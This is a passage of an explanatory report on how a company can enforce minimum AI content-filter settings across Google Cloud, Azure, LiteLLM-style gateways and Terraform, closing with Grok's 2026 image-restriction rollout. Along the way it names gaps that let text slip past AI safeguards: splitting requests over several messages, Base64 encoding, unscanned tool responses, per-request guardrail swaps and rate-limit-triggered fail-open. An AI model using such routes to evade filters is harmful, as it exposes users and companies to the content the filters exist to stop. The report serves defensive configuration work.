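Because a project can override the central minimum, the team that knows the work can make an exception the same day, without the separate account that Bedrock would require. If a new minimum starts blocking ordinary claims, the claims team can disable it for its own project without waiting for headquarters or removing it for everyone else.

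The main objection is that the person who loosens the filter may also be the one under pressure to launch the application. Nobody else has to agree, and Google doesn't require a reason. Tarn could keep most of the benefit by letting departments request custom floors but allowing only the security team to apply them. The fraud investigators would still get their exception after a second person had looked at it, though they might wait a few days.

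### Restricting the permission

To make its floors binding, Tarn should stop ordinary users from creating projects and have a central team create them instead. Developers can then work as Editors or in narrower roles. Tarn also has to withhold the permission to change a project's access rules because, as Google Cloud warns, anyone who has it can grant all other permissions.

A deny policy could be a further safeguard, because it withholds a permission from people whose roles would otherwise grant it. But deny policies cover only some permissions, according to Google Cloud's *Deny access to resources*, so Tarn would need to check that they cover the one for changing floors.

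On October 21, 2026, Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes* announced another option, custom organization policies that can require particular filters, such as prompt-injection detection, in all new or updated templates. An organization policy is a central restriction on how projects may configure their resources. As with floors, a policy set on a project replaces one from higher up by default, but only people with the Organization Policy Administrator role can set one. If Tarn gives that role only to its security team, a project's developers can't weaken the requirement.

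The new policies apply to templates, but they don't make applications use one, and Google doesn't describe them as restoring a floor that a project has disabled. Tarn still has to control who can change floors. It should also check each project's floor from time to time, with the command that displays it.

### Models and request methods

Live screening covers only part of what a company might run on Google Cloud.

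| Traffic | Can a floor screen it? | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini requests that use the `generateContent` method | Yes | Preview began July 29, 2025 |
| Google's MCP servers, which connect agents to tools and data | Yes, in preview | Since December 15, 2025 |
| PDFs and other files uploaded to Gemini | No | As of October 2026 |
| Other companies' models, such as Claude | Not listed | As of October 2026 |

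If Tarn's claims assistant uses Gemini, a floor can check a threatening letter that a policyholder pastes into the chat, but not one uploaded as a PDF. The developers have to send uploaded files to Model Armor separately to screen them. With Claude, they would have to do the same or send its traffic through a gateway that applies the filters.

Google names only `generateContent` as a supported method. Chatbots that display an answer word by word often use a separate streaming method, so Tarn should test those applications too.

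Some harmful text can also get past the filters in a supported request. As of October 2026, Model Armor examined each prompt and response without the earlier conversation, so a user could spread a harmful request over several innocent-looking messages. It also did not decode text in formats such as Base64, which disguises words as strings of letters and numbers.

### Regions

As of November 2026, Google Cloud listed 19 regions and larger areas where templates worked. By default, Model Armor processes a template's text within the same country or, for EU regions, within the EU. This limits which filters it can offer, because some rely on services elsewhere. Google Cloud's *Feature availability for templates by region* showed large differences between regions in September 2026. The table combines that list with release-note dates for regions Google has added since July 2025.

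| Region | Added | Template filters available by default |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium, Frankfurt | November 10, 2025 | All main filters |
| Madrid, Paris | March 27, 2026 | All main filters |
| Singapore | July 29, 2025 | All except malicious links |
| London, Mumbai | November 10, 2025 | All except malicious links |
| Tokyo, Toronto | March 27, 2026 | All except malicious links |
| Melbourne | March 6, 2026 | All except malicious links, since September 24, 2026 |
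| Seoul | March 27, 2026 | Sensitive data only |

All the main filters were also available in the Netherlands and in four US regions. By November, Google had added São Paulo to the list, with limited filters. Even the filter for child sexual abuse material, which Google says customers can't turn off, was unavailable by default in Toronto, in London and in the five Asian and Australian regions in the table that had limited support.

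In October 2026, Google Cloud listed even fewer places where a Gemini request could name a template: Belgium, London, Frankfurt, Singapore and Mumbai. The list may be out of date, since it leaves out the United States.

In November 2026, Google Cloud stated that floors offered all filters wherever they worked with the Agent Platform, but that in some places the text might leave the jurisdiction during processing. In London, for example, Tarn could use a template that keeps customers' text in the UK but doesn't check links, or a floor that checks links but may send the text abroad. Since August 27, 2026, Tarn has also been able to get the missing filters by switching off the data restriction for a single template.

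## Microsoft Foundry: finding deployments that fall below a required minimum

Tarn's GPT deployments on Azure start with Microsoft's default guardrail, and the security team's main problem there is finding the ones where somebody has since weakened it. Microsoft's guardrail policy sets minimum controls for model deployments. Azure then periodically runs a compliance scan, which compares each deployment's stored settings with the minimum and lists the deployments that fall below it. Unlike the central guardrail on Bedrock, a guardrail policy doesn't filter requests, so somebody has to fix the listed deployments.

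### Guardrails and their thresholds

To create a guardrail in the Foundry portal, an administrator chooses its controls and then selects the deployments and agents that will use it. Microsoft's *The Governance Layer Every Enterprise AI Agent Needs* described much the same procedure in November 2026. In Azure's API, a deployment's `raiPolicyName` property holds the name of its guardrail. Microsoft says a newly assigned guardrail takes effect immediately. If an administrator removes a deployment from its guardrail, the deployment goes back to the default. Many deployments can use the same guardrail, so one edit to it can weaken all of them.

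A classifier rates the severity of hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm in each text as safe, low, medium or high. The threshold determines which ratings the guardrail flags.

| Threshold | Flags | Ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low, medium and high severity | Safe text |
| Medium | Medium and high severity | Safe text and low severity |
| High | High severity only | Everything else |
| Off | Nothing | Everything |

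Microsoft labels Low "least restrictive" and High "most restrictive", which appears to be backwards. It also tells customers to start restrictive by choosing "higher severity thresholds" and to adjust downward later, but an engineer who did this would start with the filter that catches the least.

Customers without Microsoft's approval can't choose Off or delete the controls for these four categories on prompts and responses. The weakest violence filter they can set therefore flags only high-severity text.

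### From policy to repair

Suppose the engineer in charge of Tarn's call-centre tool followed Microsoft's advice and set the violence threshold to High. If a caller's message includes a threat that the classifier rates as medium, the guardrail now ignores it. Tarn's minimum is Medium. The security team could find and fix the deployment as follows:

1. On the Compliance page of the new Foundry portal, the team starts a policy and adds a violence control at Medium. This takes the Owner or Resource Policy Contributor role.
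2. It chooses the scope, which can be one subscription or one resource group (a container for related resources within a subscription).
3. It adds any exceptions, names the policy and submits it.
4. Azure Policy, the service that checks Azure resources against a company's rules, applies the policy and scans the deployments in its scope.
5. The portal marks the call-centre deployment "Violations detected". Anyone with access to the project can see this.
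6. Somebody opens the entry, compares the deployment's settings with the requirements and selects "Fix now". The button doesn't fix anything by itself. It opens the guardrail's settings, where the person changes the threshold to Medium and saves.

If several policies cover a deployment, it can appear in the list several times, and Microsoft advises checking all of them before changing the guardrail.

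Because the labels are confusing, Tarn should test the policy on two spare deployments, one with the threshold at Low and one at High. With a minimum of Medium, only the deployment at High should show a violation. The team can require only the kinds of control that Microsoft offers. *What's new in Microsoft Foundry* (Brady, 2026) listed guardrails with custom rules as in private preview on November 24.

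Tarn's departments have their own subscriptions, so the team has to create a policy for each one, and any new subscription will start without one. Azure Policy can also apply to groups of subscriptions, so the team could probably assign the same rules to a whole group outside the Foundry portal. The Guardrails tab on the Compliance page lists deployments' settings even where no policy applies, and Microsoft suggests using it to find subscriptions that have no content filtering.

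### Delays

Microsoft advertises compliance monitoring "in real time" in its overview of Foundry's management tools, but the documented delays are longer. The table combines Foundry's instructions with Microsoft's *Get compliance data of Azure resources*, which covers Azure Policy in general.

| Event | Documented delay |
|---|---|
| The team creates a guardrail policy | Up to 30 minutes before it appears in Foundry |
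| The team edits a guardrail policy | Up to 30 minutes before the change takes effect |
| Azure Policy receives a new assignment | About 5 minutes before the scan starts, with no set time for it to finish |
| Somebody creates or changes a deployment | About 15 minutes before its status appears |
| Azure Policy repeats its scan of all deployments | Every 24 hours, with no set time for it to finish |
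| Somebody fixes a guardrail through the portal | A few minutes before the status changes |

The deployment keeps answering requests with its weak filter the whole time. Suppose the call-centre tool handles 100 requests an hour, and the engineer creates its deployment at 6 p.m. on a Friday. By 6:15, when the violation should appear, about 25 requests have gone through the weak filter. If nobody opens the Compliance page until 9 a.m. on Monday, about 6,300 will have gone through by then.

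Most of this delay comes from waiting for a person, so a faster scan would help little. Tarn could instead set up an alert. Microsoft says Azure's logs can include violations by new and changed resources, and customers can have these log entries trigger alerts. Administrators can also start a scan by hand, but it takes a long time because it checks resources against every policy that applies to them.

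When somebody changes a resource, Azure Policy checks only that resource. A guardrail is a separate object from the deployments that use it, so if an engineer loosens a guardrail without changing the deployment, the violation might not appear until the daily scan. If the engineer restores the old threshold before then, the violation might never appear. Tarn can test this by loosening the guardrail on a spare deployment and timing how long the violation takes to appear.

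### Why a weak deployment can still go live

A guardrail policy would probably not have stopped the engineer from creating the call-centre deployment. Azure Policy compares each request to create or update a resource with the company's rules. It refuses a request that violates a rule with the "Deny" effect, but if the rule's effect is "Audit", it records the violation and lets the change go ahead.

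In March 2026, Microsoft listed four built-in rules on content filtering for model deployments, all in preview. Their only available effects were "Audit" and "Disabled", which switches the rule off. Foundry's guardrail policies probably use these rules, though Microsoft doesn't say so, because both cover the same kind of settings and, according to Microsoft, deleting a guardrail policy in Foundry also deletes an assignment in Azure Policy. Foundry's instructions also don't include a choice between reporting a weak deployment and refusing it. Tarn could check by trying to create a weak deployment in a test resource group that a policy covers.

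Azure can refuse deployments for other reasons. One built-in rule limits a company to approved models. Microsoft explains that if the company sets this rule to "Deny", deploying any other model fails with an error. Companies can also write their own rules, and Microsoft's *Control model deployment with custom policies (classic)* describes how to use them to refuse unapproved models.

Tarn might write a rule that accepts a deployment only if its `raiPolicyName` is on an approved list. Tarn would first have to check that Azure Policy can read this property. But the rule would check only the guardrail's name. Guardrails belong to individual Azure resources, so two with the same name can have different thresholds, and someone with the Foundry Account Owner role could loosen an approved guardrail later. Tarn would still need the compliance scan to check the thresholds.

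A release procedure could also close part of the gap. GitHub is a service where developers store and release software, and Microsoft provides a tool for it that runs a compliance scan and can stop a release if the scan finds a violation. Tarn could create the new deployment, scan it, and connect the call-centre tool only after the deployment passes. This would work only for teams that release through GitHub, and an engineer in a hurry might use the portal instead.

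Reporting weak deployments without refusing them is useful when a company introduces a new minimum, because the security team can see how many existing deployments fall short without interrupting any of them. A mistake in the policy produces a misleading list, whereas a wrong identifier in a Bedrock policy can make every model call fail. Once Tarn has fixed its old deployments, though, it would be better off refusing weak new ones, because a report comes only after the deployment has started taking requests.

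### When an agent's guardrail replaces the model's

An agent built in Foundry inherits the guardrail of the model deployment it uses unless the company gives the agent its own, a feature still in preview as of June 2026. The agent's own guardrail completely replaces the model's, even for risks that the agent's guardrail leaves out.

Microsoft illustrates this with a violence filter. The model's threshold is High for users' messages and final answers. The agent's threshold is Low for both, and its guardrail has no violence controls for tool calls (what the agent sends to a tool) or tool responses (what the tool sends back).

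| What the guardrail could check | Model's guardrail flags | Agent's guardrail flags | Result for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's message | High severity only | Low severity and above | Low severity and above |
| Tool call | Not applicable | Nothing | Nothing |
| Tool response | Not applicable | Nothing | Nothing |
| Final answer | High severity only | Low severity and above | Low severity and above |

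The agent's guardrail is stricter than its model's filter with users' messages and final answers, though Microsoft's labels make it look looser. Its weak point is its handling of tools. Suppose Tarn's claims assistant is an agent with this guardrail, and it fetches the neighbour's threatening letter from a document store. The letter arrives as a tool response, so the violence filter doesn't check it before the model reads it. The filter checks only the summary the agent writes for the policyholder.

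Speed is one reason to leave tools unchecked. Microsoft estimates that a guardrail adds 50 to 100 milliseconds at each point where it scans. An agent that uses five tools in turn would need 12 scans: one for the user's message, five for tool calls, five for tool responses and one for the final answer. If the scans ran one after another, they would add 0.6 to 1.2 seconds. Scanning only the user's message and the final answer would add 0.1 to 0.2 seconds.

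The replacement rule can also weaken a filter, and the compliance page may not show it. Suppose Tarn has fixed the call-centre deployment, so its violence threshold is now Medium, but an agent that uses it has its own guardrail with the threshold at High. In the notation used earlier, the strictness that a caller gets is

- *s<sub>j</sub>*<sup>agent</sup> if the agent has its own guardrail,
- otherwise *s<sub>j</sub>*<sup>deployment</sup>.

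The guardrail policy checks whether *s<sub>j</sub>*<sup>deployment</sup> ≥ *m<sub>j</sub>*. The deployment passes even though the agent ignores threats of medium severity. Microsoft's instructions for guardrail policies mention only model deployments, so Tarn shouldn't take a compliance page with no violations as evidence that its agents comply.

Tarn could avoid the problem by giving agents no guardrails of their own. It can add tool controls to the deployment's guardrail, which don't affect the model itself but should apply to any agent that inherits that guardrail. For agents that need a different guardrail, the security team can look up the settings on Foundry's Assets page. Agents that Tarn built elsewhere and only registered in Foundry need separate attention, because as of June 2026 the guardrail system didn't apply to them.

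An application can also replace a deployment's guardrail for a single request by naming another guardrail in the `x-policy-id` header sent with that request. The deployment's stored setting doesn't change, so a scan of stored settings can't detect the switch. If the looser guardrail for Tarn's doctors is in the same Azure resource as a public chatbot, the chatbot's developers could use it by naming it in that header. It would be safer to keep the two in separate resources.

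The filter's coverage also depends on how the application sends the text. In ordinary chat requests, according to Microsoft, Foundry checks the user's latest message for the four kinds of harmful content. The violence filter may miss the neighbour's letter if an application puts it in the system prompt. Some older deployments have another gap. Microsoft's *Guardrails & controls for Models sold by Azure (classic)* warned that for models on its serverless service, the built-in filter worked with only one API, so customers who used another had to add filtering themselves.

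### Exceptions and who approves them

When a company wants less filtering, Microsoft decides whether it may turn filters off, and the company decides which of its deployments may fall below its own minimum.

Only customers that have a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible programme can apply to turn guardrails partly or fully off. Turning off Microsoft's abuse monitoring requires a separate application. In 2025, Microsoft told applicants to expect a response within 5 to 10 business days, or longer in some cases. If Tarn didn't qualify, its most permissive option for the fraud investigators would be to flag only high-severity text.

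Even if Microsoft approves Tarn's request, Tarn still has to decide which applications need the change. The doctors who assess injury claims may not need it, because Microsoft's classifiers are supposed to rate violent or self-harm terms as safe when they appear in a medical context. Tarn should test the normal filter on typical claims before making an exception.

Anyone who can edit the guardrail policy that sets a company's own minimum can add exceptions to it. A policy for a subscription can exempt individual deployments or whole resource groups, while a policy for one resource group can exempt only individual deployments. Microsoft suggests exceptions for test environments and for older deployments that can't meet new requirements.

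Test deployments are reasonable candidates for an exemption, because an engineer may need to see what a model produces without the usual filter, and no customer sees the result. But the exemption is safe only to the extent that testing is kept separate from real use. Tarn's deployment called "claims-test" might be serving real policyholders, and exempting it because of its name would hide the problem. Anyone who stole Tarn's Azure credentials could also use the deployment to avoid the usual filter. Exempting a whole resource group is riskier, because the exemption would presumably cover deployments added later.

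Foundry's instructions for adding an exception don't mention a reason or an expiry date. Azure Policy's own exemptions can hold both. Microsoft gives an example that names the team that asked for the exemption, the approver, the date and an internal ticket, though it doesn't require any of these. Since each guardrail policy has an assignment in Azure Policy, Tarn should be able to attach an exemption there. If testing showed that the doctors did need a looser filter, the record could look like this:

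| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | Injury-assessment team |
| Approved by | Security team, December 1, 2026 |
| Reason | Normal filter blocks clinical descriptions of self-harm |
| Permitted change | Self-harm threshold at High instead of Medium |
| Substitute safeguards | Only verified clinicians can sign in; a supervisor reviews a sample of conversations each week |
| Expiry date | June 1, 2027 |

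Azure Policy exemptions have two categories. "Mitigated" means the company has met the policy's purpose in another way, which would suit the doctors' tool as long as the substitute safeguards work. "Waiver" means the company temporarily accepts the violation, which would suit a test deployment. Creating an exemption requires permission over both the deployment and the policy assignment, so Tarn can withhold permission over the assignment to prevent a department from exempting itself.

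The expiry date is optional, but without one a test exemption can easily outlast the test. When the date passes, Azure Policy stops applying the exemption but keeps the record, so the security team can still look up who asked for it and why. If the deployment's filter is still too weak, the deployment should then show up as a violation again.

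## Gateways: one checkpoint in front of several clouds

Tarn now has a central guardrail on Bedrock, floors on Google Cloud and a compliance scan on Azure, but it still has no single rule for all its applications. Each cloud can control only the models and deployments it hosts. To ban a new kind of text, the security team has to write the ban three times in three sets of categories, and none would cover an application that calls OpenAI's own API.

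A gateway is a server that a company places between its applications and the models they use. Applications send every request to the gateway, which applies one set of rules and forwards the request to whichever provider hosts the model. According to *LiteLLM*, by the security company NeuralTrust, the open-source gateway LiteLLM puts a single OpenAI-style API in front of many providers. If Tarn moves its claims assistant from Azure to Bedrock, it changes the destination in the gateway's settings and the filter stays in place.

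The gateway can use one cloud's filter for models on all of them. AWS's ApplyGuardrail service checks text against its guardrails without calling a Bedrock model. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics* (2025) lists self-hosted models and models outside Bedrock among the service's uses. But software has to call ApplyGuardrail for each request to those models, and Bedrock's organization policy can't force an application on Azure to do so. A gateway makes the call for every application.

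### A request through the gateway

Suppose the claims assistant uses a model on OpenAI's API, and a policyholder pastes in the neighbour's threatening letter. With the setup in LiteLLM's *Bedrock Guardrails*, as of December 2026, the request would go like this:

1. The assistant sends the letter to the gateway with a key that Tarn issued and that works only there.
2. The gateway works out which guardrails apply to the request.
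3. It sends the text to ApplyGuardrail in Frankfurt and waits for the result.
4. If the guardrail blocks the text, the gateway returns an error and OpenAI never receives the letter. If the guardrail masks personal details, the gateway can substitute the masked text.
5. The gateway forwards the request to OpenAI, using Tarn's OpenAI key.
6. It sends the model's answer to ApplyGuardrail and passes it to the assistant if the guardrail allows it.

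LiteLLM can also save time by checking the prompt while the model call runs. The policyholder still gets no answer until the check finishes, but by then OpenAI has already received the letter. For masking, and for any rule about which data may leave Tarn, the check therefore has to finish before the model call starts.

A guardrail on a LiteLLM gateway runs only on requests that ask for it, unless an administrator turns on the `default_on` setting or attaches a policy. NeuralTrust warns that this opt-in approach is "not an access control worth relying on".

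LiteLLM's *[Beta] Guardrail Policies* describes how to attach a baseline policy to all requests and give teams their own policies, which can add or remove guardrails. In one example, an internal testing team drops the masking guardrail that everyone else has. LiteLLM also describes matching policies as additive, which seems to conflict with that example. Tarn can resolve this with a test function that lists the guardrails for a given team and model. Each response's headers also list the guardrails that ran, so Tarn can check real requests too.

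The gateway's filter comes on top of any filter in the cloud. In the notation used for the other products, the strictness of requirement *j* in configuration *c* is

- max(*s<sub>j</sub>*<sup>gateway</sup>, *s<sub>j</sub>*<sup>cloud</sup>) if the request goes through the gateway,
- *s<sub>j</sub>*<sup>cloud</sup> if it doesn't.

### Streamed answers

Streaming, in which a chatbot displays an answer piece by piece, is awkward for a filter because the harmful part may come last.

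By default, LiteLLM holds back a streamed answer until the Bedrock guardrail has checked all of it, so the policyholder waits and then gets the whole answer at once. Tarn can instead let the text through as it arrives and check it at the end, but by then the policyholder may have read it. LiteLLM describes this option as detection and logging, "not prevention".

A compromise is to check the answer every few pieces, starting from the beginning each time. LiteLLM does this every five pieces by default. An answer of 400 pieces would need 80 checks covering 5 + 10 + … + 400 = 16,200 pieces, about 40 times as much text as a single check at the end. AWS charges by the amount of text, so Tarn would pay for the repeated checks.

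The default depends on the filter as well as the gateway. According to LiteLLM's *Bedrock (boto3) SDK*, most guardrails on the gateway don't hold text back. If Tarn replaced Bedrock's filter with another company's, its customers might start seeing text before the filter had checked it.

### Content that the filter doesn't check

The Bedrock guardrail on LiteLLM can't read PDFs. If a policyholder uploads the threatening letter as a PDF, the gateway rejects the request by default, which is safe but inconvenient for an insurer. An administrator can let such files through unchecked. The guardrail also doesn't check tool calls unless Tarn turns on a setting that sends them to Bedrock as text.

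The LiteLLM gateway has pass-through endpoints, which forward requests in the provider's own format. LiteLLM's *Guardrails on Pass-Through Endpoints* stated in December 2025 that guardrails were off by default on these endpoints.

AISIX, a gateway made by API7, has similar gaps. According to API7's *Guardrail Behavior*, the gateway doesn't check uploaded files or the reasoning that a model generates before its answer. A guardrail attached to one model also doesn't run when an application sends a request to a group that includes that model. Grouping models is a natural way to spread requests across several clouds. If Tarn grouped its Azure and Bedrock deployments, it would need to attach the guardrail to the group.

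### Making the gateway compulsory

A developer who calls a provider directly avoids the gateway altogether. Tarn can prevent most of this by controlling keys, permissions and network connections.

Only the gateway should hold the keys for OpenAI and other providers. Tarn should cancel the old keys, because copies may survive in code and on laptops. Inside a cloud, applications often get access through permissions instead of keys, so Tarn has to remove the permission to call models from every role except the gateway's. On Bedrock, it has to do this for both endpoints. Tarn can also block all its servers except the gateway from connecting to the providers' addresses.

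These measures work only for accounts that the security team knows about, so the team needs an inventory of every cloud and provider account, with an owner for each. Invoices and expense claims can reveal accounts that departments opened themselves. Bills can also reveal requests that bypassed the gateway. If OpenAI charged Tarn for 12,000 requests on a day when the gateway forwarded 10,000, about 2,000 took another route.

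Even a complete inventory of Tarn's accounts leaves out employees' personal accounts. An employee can photograph a claim letter and upload it to a chatbot on their own phone. Purchased software can also bypass Tarn's gateway. If Tarn's claims-management package gains a "summarize" button, the vendor's servers may call a model directly with the vendor's key. Tarn can block chatbot websites on office computers and ask vendors which models and filters they use, but it has to rely on staff rules and contracts for the rest.

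Keeping all the keys in one place also makes the gateway a valuable target. On March 24, 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM that appear to have included code to steal cloud credentials and other secrets. The versions were available for about 40 minutes, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), and customers who ran the official container image were unaffected. Attackers also exploited two flaws in LiteLLM itself that year, according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-42208* (2026) and Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)*. Tarn would need to install updates quickly, use a fixed version that it has checked, and give each key as few permissions as possible.

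### When the filter is unavailable

A gateway that calls an outside filter needs a rule for when the filter doesn't respond. The gateway can fail closed, which blocks the request, or fail open, which lets the request through unchecked.

Suppose ApplyGuardrail is unreachable for 45 minutes while Tarn handles 1,200 requests an hour, so the outage affects 900 requests. Assume 0.2% of them are harmful and 4% contain card numbers the guardrail would have masked.

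| Result | Failing closed | Failing open |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests that get an error | About 898 | 0 |
| Harmful requests that reach the model unchecked | 0 | About 2 |
| Requests that send unmasked card numbers to the provider | 0 | About 36 |

The two harmful requests still have to get past the model's training, and on Azure past Microsoft's default guardrail. Tarn might accept that risk to keep 898 customers' requests working. Nothing else would mask the card numbers, though, so the guardrail that masks them should fail closed. AISIX has a separate failure setting for each guardrail, which would let Tarn make both choices. It also has built-in filters for keywords and personal data that run inside the gateway and would keep working during the outage.

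Failing closed can be slow as well as inconvenient. In the sample setup in API7's *AWS Bedrock Guardrails*, the gateway waits up to two seconds for Bedrock before it blocks the request. With some filters, LiteLLM can retry a check, and each retry has the same time limit as the first attempt. With a limit of five seconds and one retry, a customer could wait ten seconds for an error message.

A gateway that fails open can keep letting requests through unchecked long after an outage would have ended. NeuralTrust explains that the fail-open setting in its filter for LiteLLM also applies when credentials are rejected or rate limits are exceeded. If the filter's key expired, all of Tarn's requests would go through unchecked until somebody noticed the warning in the logs. An attacker might also be able to switch the filter off by sending enough requests to exceed its rate limit. Tarn should set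 an alert for every request that skips the filter.

Companies shouldn't assume they know the default, because it varies by filter and software version. On LiteLLM, a request fails if the gateway can't reach Bedrock's filter, but LiteLLM's *Gray Swan Cygnal Guardrail* describes a filter that fails open by default. AISIX failed open by default until version 0.11.0. Fiddler, which sells another filter, warns that LiteLLM versions before 1.91.0 accept the `fail_on_error` setting but silently ignore it. Tarn can find out what its gateway does by cutting off the filter in a test environment.

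### Keeping data in a region

If a customer's data has to stay in the EU, the gateway, the filter, the model and the logs all have to be there. A single gateway in Virginia would break the rule even if it forwarded every European request to a model in Frankfurt.

The filter's location is easy to overlook. LiteLLM's *PANW Prisma AIRS* describes a filter from the security company Palo Alto Networks that uses a US address by default. If Tarn installed it on a gateway in Frankfurt without changing the address, the gateway would send Tarn's European customers' messages to the United States for checking.

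Bedrock's guardrails have a more capable "Standard" tier, which as of June 2025 required customers to let AWS process text in other regions within the same geography. That could satisfy a rule about keeping data in Europe, but not one about keeping it in Germany. Some filters also aren't available in every region. When AWS launched its individual guardrail checks in June 2026, it offered them in London and Stockholm but not in Frankfurt.

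Tarn could run a gateway in each of its four regions and either connect them to a shared database or keep them separate. With the shared database in LiteLLM's *Multi-Region Deployment*, all the gateways use the same keys, teams and stored settings, though updates may reach some regions late. But keeping the records in one place may break a data-location rule, and a database failure can affect every region. Rate limits may not be shared, because LiteLLM counts requests separately in each region. A limit of 100 requests a minute would then allow 400 across the four regions.

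Separate gateways keep their own databases, so each region's records can stay in that region. LiteLLM's *Global Control Plane* describes a central tool for managing these gateways, which keep serving requests if the tool fails. The tool doesn't synchronize most of their settings, so Tarn could end up with four gateways that enforce different policies unless it has another way to keep the policies the same.

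### Settings as version-controlled files

One way to keep the settings consistent is to write them in files and have software apply the same files everywhere, which engineers call infrastructure as code. They keep the files in a version-control system, which records who changed each line and can require a second person to approve the change.

*Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (Yang, Guan and colleagues, 2025) explains how this works in Terraform, the most widely used tool. The files describe the settings the company wants, called the desired state. The live state is what the cloud is running. Terraform also keeps a record of the resources it manages. The `terraform plan` command compares the desired state with the live state and lists the changes that would make them match, and `terraform apply` makes those changes.

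Suppose Tarn's file sets a violence threshold of Medium, and an engineer loosens it to High in the Foundry portal. The next plan shows the difference. The security team can then apply the file to restore Medium, or approve a change to the file if the engineer had a good reason.

Automatic repair can make things worse. If an engineer tightens a filter by hand during an attack, reapplying the old file would loosen it again. Yang and colleagues built a system that does the reverse, updating the files to match engineers' manual changes. In 372 test cases, its first update was correct about 80% of the time. This could save a lot of work with ordinary settings, but with safety settings it could turn an engineer's shortcut into the company's official minimum. When the file and the live setting differ, a person should decide which one is right.

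Terraform also can't detect resources created outside it. If a Tarn developer opens a new endpoint by hand, the plan can show no differences while the endpoint runs without a filter. Yang and colleagues' system searches the cloud's activity logs for such resources, and Tarn could compare those logs with its inventory. The gateway's own settings need checking too, because administrators can create LiteLLM policies in the web interface as well as in a file.

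The file may itself be wrong. Verdet, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2025), who examined the security practices in 812 open-source projects, point out that writing settings as scripts doesn't automatically prevent misconfigurations. A mistake in a shared file can reach all of Tarn's regions within minutes, so the team should introduce changes in stages:

1. A second person reviews the change, and the team applies it to a test gateway.
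2. One region runs the new rule in monitor mode, which AISIX offers for recording what a guardrail would have blocked.
3. The team adjusts the rule and turns on blocking in that region.
4. The other regions follow, and the team compares every gateway with the file.

The regions differ on purpose during the rollout, so the team should set a date for finishing it. The team should also use the same gateway version everywhere, because two versions may treat the same file differently.

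### How often settings drift

There is little evidence on how often this happens. *RIVA* (2026) describes cloud resources as "frequently" diverging from their files, but that isn't a rate. In interviews at a major cloud provider, Yang and colleagues heard that engineers change settings by hand to fix urgent faults, try out performance settings and investigate bugs.

*Demo* (Bhagvanthakur, 2026) cites a figure that two-thirds of organizations see measurable drift every week. The figure comes from a 2024 report by Firefly, which sells tools for finding drift, so it isn't independent.

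Even routine changes create opportunities for drift. *RoutingBench* (2026) reports about 43 configuration changes a day in a large cloud network during one week in February 2025, including 3.57 a day to the rules that filter traffic. Most of these were presumably intentional. At that rate there would be about 1,300 filter changes a year, and if engineers failed to record 1% of them, about 13 would leave the live settings different from the files.

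Tarn could get a better estimate by running the comparison every day and counting the differences. It would have to separate the important ones from routine changes, such as a cloud adding servers when traffic rises. Bhagvanthakur tested a tool that ranks changes by severity, using 62 changes he had introduced himself. Showing only the more serious ones cut the alerts from 62 to 17 but missed one of the eight security changes. The paper reports this as 94% coverage, but seven out of eight is 87.5%. The tool rates any change it has no rule for as medium, so the shorter list would omit it. Tarn should therefore add a rule that ranks every change to a guardrail as critical.

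## Grok in 2026: image restrictions that differed by country and by app

Tarn needs one minimum across clouds that other companies own. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had a simpler task with its chatbot Grok, because xAI and Musk's social network X controlled Grok's main apps. When they restricted Grok's image tools in January 2026, the restrictions still varied by app and country.

On X, people could tag the Grok account in a public post and get an image in a reply visible to everyone. They could also talk to Grok inside X or use an editing button that X put on pictures. xAI also ran a standalone Grok website and app, which included Grok Imagine, a tool for making images and videos. xAI had added an image generator with an adult "spicy mode" in the summer of 2025, according to Desmarais in *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images*.

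By the new year, many users were asking Grok to undress people in photographs. *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), published on January 5 by the European non-profit AI Forensics, analysed more than 20,000 images from the Grok account. It found people in minimal clothing, mostly women, in 53% of them. A Google model classified 2% of the images, or about 400, as showing people who looked 18 or younger. The New York Times (2026) later analysed 525,000 images that Grok posted in the first week of January, an average of 75,000 a day.

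### What X announced

X imposed its first restriction on January 9, when it limited image generation and editing through the Grok account to paying subscribers. MediaPost's *X Limits Grok AI Image Generation To Paying Subs* pointed out that the official Grok app still let anyone make images for free. According to TechSpot (2026), free users could also still edit images on X without going through the Grok account.

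A subscriber limit checks a user's account but does not filter content, so a subscriber could still ask for the same picture. Payment details make it easier to identify someone who breaks the law, which may deter some people. A critic told Fortune (2026) that the limit showed the company would "double down".

On January 14, X went further. It announced three measures, which Kurtenbach (2026), in *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*, and the German broadcaster DW both quoted:

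1. The Grok account would no longer edit images of real people to put them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. This applied to every user, including subscribers.
2. X would geoblock the generation of images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing in places where it is illegal. The geoblock applied "via the Grok account and in Grok in X".
3. Only subscribers could create or edit images, so that X could hold people who abused the tool accountable.

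X announced a general rule for editing existing photographs, but its rule for generating new images, which can start from a written description, depended on local law. Under the announced rules, a subscriber in a country with no relevant law could still ask the Grok account for a new picture of a real person in a bikini.

The table shows only what X announced, not what its tools did.

| Access route | Subscribers only, January 9 | Editing rule, January 14 | Geoblock, January 14 |
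|---|---|---|---|
| Grok account on X | Yes | Yes, everywhere | Where illegal |
| Grok chatbot inside X | Unclear | Not named | Where illegal |
| Editing button on X | Unclear | Not named | Not named |
| Standalone website and app | No | Not named | Not named |

The biggest omission from the restrictions was the standalone app. Users who found that the Grok account had become stricter could try the app instead, and Grok Imagine had been designed to allow adult content.

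### How a geoblock works

To geoblock a function, a service estimates where a user is, usually from the internet address of the connection. It may also use the country on the account or the payment card. It then switches the function off if the user seems to be in a place on its list of blocked locations.

Whether X's geoblock applied depended on both the access route and the country. Suppose Grok had four access routes in each of 50 countries, and 20 of those countries banned this kind of image. A geoblock on two routes in those 20 countries would cover 40 of the 200 combinations of route and country. The other 160 would depend on any other safeguards X and xAI had applied.

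Someone has to judge where the law requires a geoblock and keep that list of places up to date. X didn't publish its list in the announcement, though it said it was applying the geoblock in the UK. TechSpot reported that X did this to comply with a law against creating nonconsensual deepfakes. X made the announcement about three weeks before that offence took effect on February 6. A company that waited for each law to take effect would have to watch dozens of legislatures.

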